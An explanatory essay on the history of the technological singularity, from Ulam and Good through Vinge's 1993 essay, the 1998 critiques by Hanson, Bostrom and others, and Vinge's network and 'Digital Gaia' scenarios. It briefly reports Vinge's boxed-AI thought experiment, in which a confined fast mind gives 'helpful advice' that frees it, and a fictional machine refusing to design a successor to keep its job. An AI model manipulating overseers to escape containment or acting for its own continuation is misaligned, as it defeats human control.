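# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and the idea of a collective superintelligence

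## Where the terms "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human models of what comes next stop working. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the term this meaning in the 1980s and later capitalized it as "the Singularity." His meaning does not require anything to become infinite. The older term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who used it for a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. Many writers now treat the two as the same idea, though they began separately.

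Vinge (1944–2024), a computer scientist and novelist, taught mathematics at San Diego State University for almost three decades and retired in 2000 to write full time. His novella *True Names* (1981) made his reputation with an early version of cyberspace, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* notes. Three of his novels, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End*, won the Hugo Award, one of the main prizes in science fiction. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024. Vinge had published the concept of the singularity ten years before his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity", which the Locus obituary *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credits with introducing it. He also looked for precursors himself.

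### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

One of those precursors is a single sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who did founding work in game theory and early electronic computing. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was advancing faster and faster and changing the way people live. This seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

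Ulam does not date the conversation or say who put the matter that way. In the same paragraph he puts quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks, about how the interests of humanity may change, but not around this one. The papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include the draft that Ulam sent to J. Robert Oppenheimer at the Institute for Advanced Study on 30 December 1957, which already contains the sentence, also without quotation marks. Ulam warned that he had written in haste, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. It is therefore safest to read "essential singularity" as Ulam's summary of the conversation, and possibly as his own phrase. The term has a technical meaning in mathematics, where a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, finite or infinite. That meaning would fit a history that nobody can extrapolate, but nothing in the memoir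 shows that either man meant the phrase that precisely.

Ulam's sentence is about the pace of technology and doesn't mention anyone building a superhuman mind. Worry about that pace is older. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. Adams later extended the law to thought, and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

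In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge distinguished his view from von Neumann's. He agreed that the situation would become unknowable, but for him the fundamental reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". Technology can accelerate while people still do all the inventing, and a person who fell behind could in principle catch up by study. But study may not be enough if something smarter than people does the inventing.

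### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument that machines could come to out-invent their makers is Good's. He held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he wrote it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He drew the consequence in one further sentence, which unpacks as follows:

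1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human being could.
4. Those better machines would be better designers in their turn, and could design machines better still.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

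Good needs the fourth step but does not write it out. By his definition, the machine would design better than any human engineer. It is less certain that a runaway would follow. His thought seems to be that because people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people could build a better one. But he compares the machine with any one man, and it takes a team to build a computer. A machine might outclass every engineer on a team and still fall short of the whole team, with its division of labour and accumulated know-how. To start the explosion, Good needs a machine that outperforms the whole enterprise that built it, or enough ultraintelligent machines to form a rival enterprise. He also needs each round of improvement to be large and quick enough to keep the process going, but he offers little support for this beyond the word "unquestionably".

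Good did answer two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its gains in ability to produce further gains.

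Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso concerns whether people can safely leave the inventing to the machine. On his reasoning, the explosion would follow whether or not the machine was docile. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, but a few pages later he allows that the human race might become redundant. He suggested, half in play, that the machine's value would be one "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

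Good's dates were wrong, including his earlier guess of 1978, offered "for what it is worth" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He then thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, researchers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

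By the 1965 paper Good had become more cautious about the date, writing only that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. None did, but his argument does not depend on the forecast. The failed forecast does show that the argument is of little use for predicting timing. His guess about the design has held up better: a very large artificial neural network that learns by positive and negative reinforcement and handles ordinary language with ease.

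### Vinge's panel and his column in *Omni*

Vinge's use of "singularity" combines the idea of an unknowable future with that of a machine that surpasses its makers. In the 2001 interview, he recalled realizing on a scientific panel in 1982 that if anyone ever achieved a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. They would also be in some sense unknowable, since "the creative impetus would not be from us". He said he first used the term "technological singularity" on that panel.

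Vinge (2012), in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, retold the story and added a sequel. He was on a river boat in Pittsburgh with the roboticist Hans Moravec, he thought after the same panel. Moravec said that he did not mind the term and understood the reason for it, but that a person who enhanced his own intelligence in step with the hardware would find the passage smooth and understand what was going on the whole way. "And I intend to ride that curve," he finished. This is a fair objection to any flat claim that the future will be unintelligible, because that depends on who is trying to understand it. Vinge still held in 2012 that the rise of superhuman intelligence would be unintelligible, even to people who could somehow send a friend ahead to report back, but his claim is strongest for people who do not enhance their own intelligence.

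Both accounts of the panel are Vinge's own, from nineteen and thirty years later. The earliest printed use of the term that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has found is in his column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. The column was an opinion piece of about 900 words, headed "First Word". Vinge calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote in the column that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. Human history would then reach a kind of singularity, a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", after which people would no longer be able to make sense of the world.

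In mathematics, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and ceases to give meaningful results. Theoretical models of a black hole predict such a point at its centre, where gravity would compress all the mass into an infinitesimal volume and physicists can no longer use the equations to tell what happens. Vinge's analogy is with this breakdown of the model, since we cannot use what we know of human history to tell what happens once the leading actors are no longer human.

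Vinge said in the column that science fiction writers were already running into the singularity, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. If a writer extends present trends a hundred years, the resulting world has been shaped by minds greater than the writer's own, and the writer cannot say what those minds would want or do. For a story set more than a century ahead, Vinge's remedy was a nuclear war in the intervening years, which would set back progress enough to keep the world and its characters intelligible. He said in 2001 that almost all his science fiction since the column had dealt with this problem.

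In the column, Vinge showed little interest in how the greater intelligences would come about. Fisher and Severini, who call the column the first published statement that the technological singularity is inevitable, report his view that the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". That is reasonable for a novelist, who can't foresee the future however the new minds arrive. But the means matter to anyone who wants to know what sort of thing will exceed us, and Vinge discussed them in his 1993 essay.

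### One mind or several

None of these writers discusses the word "intelligence" at length, but they use it in much the same way, to mean the ability to solve problems and invent. Good notes that people sometimes define it as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, and he defines his machine entirely by how well it performs intellectual activities. Vinge writes in his 1993 essay, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Vernor Vinge*, that even animals can "adapt to problems and make inventions", though often no faster than natural selection works, while people can run "what if's" in their heads. Intelligence in this sense does not require consciousness. In 1962 Good thought that machines might feel pleasure and pain, but he also noted that a homing missile behaves as if it were motivated, and his argument for an intelligence explosion would apply equally to machines that feel nothing.

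A standard of that kind can apply to a group as well as to a single mind, since research laboratories and engineering firms also solve problems and invent. Good's definition refers to "a machine", and readers have naturally pictured just one, whereas Vinge's 1983 sentence uses the plural "intelligences". But in 1962 Good expected that machines would communicate with one another so as to act as a single machine, probably in a hierarchy. This would give them an advantage over human committees, which have to rely on speech, a slower means of communication. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He even imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to connect themselves.

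In a note to the same essay, he considered the possibility that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, but he did not refute this one. He also wrote in 1965 that, until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from men and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship.

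The intelligence that exceeds us might be many minds rather than one, with people among them and none superhuman alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "collective superintelligence" to a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Good's remark about definitions makes the choice between one mind and many look like a matter of wording, and for machines that share everything at once it may be. But the difference is real for a group whose members must explain themselves to one another slowly, and can misunderstand or disagree. Such a group might think worse than its best member, or much better, and it might or might not be able to use its discoveries to become better at making new ones.

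## What Vinge argued in 1993

Vinge's *Omni* column announced the singularity without giving much of an argument for it. He supplied one ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The steps of his reasoning lie scattered through the essay. In order, they are:

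1. Technology will be able to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.
2. If people can create it, someone will, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage.
3. When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster.
4. That progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.
5. Therefore we will reach a point, the Singularity, at which our models of the world fail and we have to discard them.

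The idea that intelligent machines would make more intelligent ones is Good's, but Vinge put it more cautiously. He wrote that there "seems no reason why" progress would not take this form, whereas Good had written "unquestionably". Good wrote only of machines, while Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect.

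Vinge wrote that superhumanity was for him the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, we would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them. Faster progress alone would not make our models fail, so his argument depends on minds that are better than ours as well as faster, but most of his evidence is about speed.

### Why he expected it so soon

Vinge's evidence for the first step was computer hardware, which had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for several decades. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on that trend. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, so he committed himself to fixed dates that could prove him wrong. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2010, he told an artificial intelligence conference that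 he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, on the same schedule (Vinge 2010).

A hardware trend is better evidence for the early date than for the late one, because we can use it to estimate when trying to build human-level intelligence becomes reasonable, but not how long the attempts will take to succeed. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to try on hardware weaker than a brain. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain.

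Vinge was also more confident because he saw four routes, only one of which has to work. This would be a strong argument if the routes were independent, but he noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware. If, for example, each route had a one-in-four chance and all were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 68 per cent. If the three that need hardware either all succeed or all fail, the chance drops to about 44 per cent.

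Vinge based his claim that progress would speed up on a comparison with evolution. Because people can test ideas in their heads, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that if machines ran such simulations much faster still, we would enter a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Developments that people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would then probably happen within the next century.

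The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the speed of thinking governs the speed of progress in this way. In 1998 he organised a symposium to have the idea examined more critically. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 1998). Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed for two weeks on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

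In the discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson cited two facts against the comparison. Progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although the human brain had not become any faster. Over the last century, computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that the world's computers might still be too weak to contribute significantly, and that there was presumably a threshold below which simulation tools matter little.

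Hanson's facts show that faster processors are neither necessary for faster progress nor enough to guarantee it. But they can't rule out Finney's threshold, because people did nearly all the thinking throughout the history they cover. A program may test a thousand designs in a second, but if an engineer has to choose the designs and interpret the results, the engineer's speed limits progress. Vinge's comparison with evolution is strongest for machines that can do the whole job of inventing.

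### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He wrote that progress towards it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

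This is a good argument against relying on a ban by one country. It is harder to apply to the final step, building a superhuman machine, because Vinge also held that people could not use such a machine as their tool any more than rabbits can use people. A government that believed him would have little to gain from building one first. The argument is stronger if nobody can tell which step is the final one, and Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. If each competitor keeps taking one more profitable step, one of them could build a superhuman machine without any of them having chosen to.

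Vinge thought competition also undermined the idea of building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and competing people would favour the more dangerous model. But he did not think people were helpless. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off however large it is. The people who start it have some freedom to choose the initial conditions, though they may not know which choices are right.

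Vinge later became more guarded about inevitability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a contributor to the symposium, had argued that the Singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge replied that he wanted to agree with both claims, but that many of the most successful ideologies had paired the same claims, whether or not they were true. In September 2005, Vinge (2005) told an audience of futurists that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", although he still considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future.

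### Fast minds and better minds

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines physically and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being a prisoner in a house with limited data access to the outside, held by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every half-minute that passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

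He called this form of superintelligence, a human-equivalent mind run very fast, "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. To illustrate it, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind so much that it lived through a thousand years, and asked whether all that "doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

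Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no. The extra time gives the dog only more of the thoughts it can already have. He applied the example only to speed, but it seems to hold for numbers too. A thousand dogs living one year have as much experience between them as one dog living a thousand years, and there is no more reason to expect human insight from them. If people are in the same position, running a human mind faster or hiring many more people of the same kind would solve more problems of the sort people already solve, but would never amount to strong superhumanity.

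It isn't clear that people are in the same position as the dog. A thousand years of human living did produce new knowledge, because people talk, write things down and teach one another. Someone born in the year 1000 could not have worked out calculus and the germ theory of disease alone, but humanity did so with the same kind of brain. A fast human mind with a good memory and a library might therefore get very far. Vinge added in parentheses that if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed, "we might see something different". That concession matters for groups too, because the connections between a group's members are a kind of wiring that can be changed without changing the members.

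The distinction also shows a weak point in Vinge's argument. His evidence for faster progress concerns machines that run simulations more quickly, which is weak superhumanity. His claim that human models will fail depends on strong superhumanity, and he said as much when he wrote that our best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He therefore needs a reason to expect the weak kind to lead to the strong kind. In the essay he says only that if people can build a machine equal to a human being, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

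The philosopher Max More attacked this step in the symposium. He was confident that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that much more intelligent machines would follow automatically, since human-level researchers already exist and have not yet made themselves much smarter. Vinge replied that, in his experience, most people found human-level machines hard to believe in and the next step easy, but this does not support the step itself. In the email discussion, Vinge accepted a similar limit for uploads, human minds copied into computers. Finney and colleagues record his remark that, in their most conservative form, uploads would give only weak superhumanity. The outside world would see something superhuman, but the uploaded people would not become much greater "within themselves".

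### How it could fail

Vinge took seriously the possibility that nothing of the kind would happen. One reason was that everyone might have misjudged the hardware. He described a workshop on building a thinking machine, which the supercomputer company Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue, but they disagreed widely about the power of the brain:

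- A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of it, which means a factor of a thousand.
- The majority accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years.
- Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believed. In that case the gap might be as wide as ten orders of magnitude, a factor of ten billion.

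How much these estimates matter depends on how fast hardware improves. If its power doubles every two years from 1992, computers close a thousandfold gap in about 20 years, by 2012, which is inside Vinge's window. Even at that steady rate, a ten-billionfold gap would take about 66 years to close, until the late 2050s, almost three decades after his window ends.

Vinge thought that if the gap between computers and the human brain was that wide, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because each generation of chips is more complex to design and machines might never become clever enough to take over the work. He expected the same result if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right in arguing against thinking machines. We would have very powerful computers that never "woke up". People would probably regard this as a golden age, but it would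 also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a similar future.

By 1998, Vinge's doubts had shifted towards software. In his reply to More, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that no Singularity would come. The best explanation he could think of was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to the Counterpoint, a software system's maximum effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness, meaning speed, bandwidth and memory.

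If E is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware and k a constant, then at best

E = k × log₁₀ H

and with ten times the hardware

k × log₁₀ (10H) = k × log₁₀ H + k = E + k.

So each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same amount, k, to the software's effectiveness, however good the software already is. If hardware doubles every two years, a tenfold gain takes between six and seven years. The software therefore improves linearly while the hardware grows exponentially. Each doubling of effectiveness also takes longer than the last. Going from 6k to 12k requires hardware a million times more powerful, which takes about 40 years. Doubling again, to 24k, requires hardware a trillion times more powerful still, which takes about 80 more.

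Vinge said that he was not claiming the Counterpoint as a true principle, and he called his statement of it "a bungle" because he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software. Nobody can test the Counterpoint without an agreed measure, since the same series of programs might follow a logarithm when effectiveness is measured by test scores and a straight line when it is measured by money saved.

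A logarithm also has no ceiling, so under the Counterpoint alone, progress would continue slowly until hardware stopped improving. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) explained how hardware could stop improving. Projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Buyers lose interest in advanced hardware that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down their schedules. Moore's Law then fails without any physical barrier, and materials research stagnates, partly because researchers lack better computers. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving, since its structure is simple and regular. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking what had happened to the Singularity.

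In 1998 Vinge wrote that he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on building large systems by deterministic "software engineering". If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He thought people would trust such systems even with lives, as they had long trusted animals. In April 2005 Vinge (2005) told a USENIX computing conference that hardware might at last be good enough for older biological ideas such as neural networks, and that programming might become an exercise in training or teaching. Developers now train the leading AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. This counts against the Counterpoint by Vinge's test, though he offered the test as a guess.

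### Whether anyone could understand what came next

Vinge was used to people who doubted that machines could ever equal human beings, but he noticed that the contributors to Hanson's symposium mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared our position to that of a goldfish trying to understand people.

Hanson thought the comparison wrongly assumed that minds can be ranked and that none can understand a mind ranked far above it. A goldfish can't understand us because it has no grasp of abstractions at all, but people have general language and logic and already know a good deal about how minds can work. If superhuman minds turned out to need new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. He added that groups already understand and manage things that no single member could. He thought the future gets gradually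 harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point at which foresight suddenly becomes impossible.

Bostrom objected that Vinge's use of "Singularity" combined three separate claims: that progress will become nearly vertical, that superintelligence will arrive, and that we can't predict what follows. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third. Bostrom rejected the third, or at least doubted it, because it is so strong. If it were impossible to know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could foresee the effect of doing one thing instead of another. He thought that some prediction was possible. If several superintelligences competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. A superintelligence would also probably have the values that its makers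 gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. We might be unable to imagine its experiences and still predict much of what it would do.

Finney made the related point that a butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it avoids large animals, which protects it well enough from a person with a net. In work published with colleagues, he suggested that we could likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that matter to us without following the thoughts behind them. How reassuring this is depends on the case, since avoiding large animals doesn't help a butterfly when a person decides to drain the meadow.

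In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that if it arrives, it will bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He did not think anything had to become infinite, and agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something would.

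Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson on unknowability. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhumanity increasingly plausible. As an example of that view, he noted that the self-aware part of a person is probably a small fraction of what goes on in the mind. A superhuman mind might also have a conscious part no deeper than a human's, at the top of a vast organisation of simpler processes that gave it extraordinarily good "intuition". We could perhaps talk to such a creature and understand its decisions, but have no hope of checking how it had reached them.

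Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who treated "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. Exasperated, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" on the list and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

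The complaint is partly fair, because hardly anyone would deny that a world full of superhuman minds would be harder to understand than the Industrial Revolution, and "qualitatively" is too vague to test. But Bostrom's objection does not apply to the weaker claim. If people can foresee a little, they have a reason to prepare, which they would lack if they could foresee nothing. Vinge did not keep to the weaker claim for long in public. In 2007 he told an audience that events beyond the Singularity were as unimaginable to us as "opera is to a flatworm". Three years later he asked whether anyone now knew more about the world after the Singularity, and answered no, because the intelligence of its leading players would be beyond us.

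### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge's two claims leave open how quickly the change would come, and Hanson complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about its speed. Vinge's argument for those opinions again depended on the comparison with evolution. Machines will run simulations faster than brains can, he argued, so the speed-up may look instantaneous to humans.

In his talk of September 2005, Vinge distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than a hundred hours and comes without obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff was plausible and even likely. In 1998 he had ranked the possibilities on the email list, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. The first was a very hard takeoff that starts in a "fine-grained" system of many small networked devices.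 The second was that programmers never learn to manage complexity, so no Singularity happens. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines as a single organism, which Vinge expected to develop very gently.

The two outcomes Vinge considered most likely, the most violent singularity and no singularity at all, both depend on whether very large distributed systems can be made to work. Progress stalls if programmers never master them. If such systems do begin to work, the hardware for a superhuman mind is already in place everywhere, so no new machines have to be built first.

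Vinge said in 2005 that he had reason to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he called "a Very Bad Thing". A hard takeoff would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, with precursors like those of an earthquake or an avalanche, and people might have no chance to plan rationally. It could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or with a company trying to get ahead in the market.

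Vinge was most frightened by the prospect of an arms race. In his 1998 reply he described two states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that the first to succeed would win a final victory. Each side spies on the other with better and better technology. The race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big chances. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event". In 1993 he had argued that the same kind of competition made the Singularity unstoppable.

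Vinge thought banning the research would be futile, so he looked for ways to make a soft takeoff more likely. He said in 2005 that the most attractive was to amplify human intelligence, so that researchers could keep up with events as the runaway approached, and to use the internet to bring very large numbers of thoughtful people to the problem.

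## Vinge's own account of networks and group minds

Vinge's hope that large numbers of people could help to steer the transition goes back to his 1993 essay. In one of the four routes it lists, networks "(and their associated users)" may "wake up" as a superhuman "entity". *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version he published in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* the same year, drops the parentheses around the users and changes "entity" to "entities". An editor may have made these changes. In both versions people are part of what wakes up, but it is uncertain how many minds would result.

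### Amplified people and teams in 1993

Vinge thought that people who spoke of creating superhuman intelligence usually meant an AI project. He called the alternative intelligence amplification, or IA, which means raising human ability through computers, interfaces and networks instead of building a separate machine mind. He counted every improvement in people's ability to find and share information as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. By this low standard, IA was already well under way, mostly through developers who did not think of their work that way. Vinge guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, though nobody would call that person superhuman.

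Vinge considered intelligence amplification (IA) very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than AI alone. In people, the hardest development problems are already solved, so an engineer can start from a working mind, whereas an AI researcher has to work out what a mind is and then build one. Vinge found precedents in biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, or cooperation between organisms, is the great driving force in evolution. On Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, however, living things later dispensed with the crystals, which makes that precedent less comforting than it looks.

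Vinge listed projects that computer science departments could start at once. Some paired a person with a machine, such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. Another was to use local area networks, which link the computers in one office or building, to make human teams that are more effective than their members. Companies already sold software for this as "groupware". Vinge suggested regarding the group's activity as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order for it, like those that committees follow. The software might keep the group's attention on its task better than an ordinary meeting does, and separate each member's expertise from that member's ego. He meant this only for teams with a common task. In a political meeting, he thought, the automation would just enforce the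 power of whoever made the rules. His proposal therefore leaves out groups whose members disagree about what they want, including humanity as a whole.

Vinge expected the most from the Internet, which was progressing faster than anything else on his list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web. System administrators used it to help one another, and he believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken under their own complexity without this "group mind". Usenet shows that people can use a network to quickly find someone who knows the answer, but it is weaker evidence that a network can produce ideas beyond any of its members.

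Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer than AI, but after reviewing his proposals, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options. An informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with a human core. He wrote that even the egalitarian version, an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind, could look like a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth.

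### Whether humanity is already superhuman

In 2005 Vinge repeated a comic version of the same worry from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis said that if we are going to turn ourselves into gods, there is only one person he would trust to go first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge thought the objection valid, apart from the punchline. Since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, he wanted public research to be strongly encouraged and to benefit as many people as possible. Besides the democratic argument for this, he said that "humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", which technology could draw on a little at a time.

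This is a better answer to the fear of an elite than to the fear of inherited violence, because amplifying everyone also amplifies the violent. Vinge seems to have trusted the wisdom of everyone else to restrain them.

His remark also raises a puzzle. If the Singularity comes when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and humanity as a whole already counts as greater than human, then the Singularity should already have happened. In the 1998 email discussion recorded by Finney and colleagues, Vinge recalled hearing a similar view at a 1982 artificial intelligence conference, where someone in the audience thought humanity and its machines had merged into one organism centuries ago. Damien Sullivan argued much the same on the list. He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and he concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity had already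 happened or we were in it.

The puzzle disappears if we compare the group with humanity so far instead of with one person. A firm can outdo any one person, but firms have always done so, and our models of history already include them. Those models would fail only if a group went far beyond what humanity has been so far. Vinge did not make this distinction in 2005, but in 2012 he compared people on the Internet with "all human intellectual institutions of the past", which is closer to the right comparison.

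### The Internet and Digital Gaia

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), which ended with Vinge's essay *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008). He expected the singularity to come through some combination of five scenarios. He had described four of them in 1993: AI, intelligence amplification (IA), biomedical improvement of the brain, and the Internet scenario, in which humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the fifth, "Digital Gaia", the network of microprocessors inside everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as such a being.

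Digital Gaia was new to the list, though Vinge had written in 1993 that if networking spread into embedded devices, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". The hard takeoff he ranked most likely in 1998 also arose from this kind of fine-grained system. The name alludes to the idea that the living Earth is a single self-regulating system.

At the Singularity Summit in 2012, Vinge explained how Digital Gaia would work. Almost every object would contain a microprocessor with sensors, and perhaps some means of acting on the world. No device would be especially intelligent, but each could identify and locate itself and communicate with others a few metres away. The devices would relay messages, so any one could reach any other. With the network complete, Vinge said, "reality itself would wake up". He guessed that the world was about five per cent of the way there.

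Digital Gaia scared Vinge more than any of the other routes. He held up a ballpoint pen and remarked that everyone knew what would happen if he let go of it, just as everyone knew that the doors at the end of the room would still be there after the talk. He feared that a world run by Digital Gaia would be only as stable as the financial markets. People would start to game it, as they game markets, and he knew no more about how to deal with that than about how to fix the markets. If the interactions of thousands of devices determine whether a door opens, we can trust the door only as far as we can predict those interactions, even when each device does exactly what its maker intended.

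The two network scenarios would also look different to people living through them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the singularity might happen without our noticing. In his essay in Zorpette and Horgan's report, Vinge replied that the Internet scenario was the most likely to leave room for argument about whether it had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, since the everyday world would become so strange. It would also be "nothing like human", whereas most of the intelligence in the Internet scenario would come from people.

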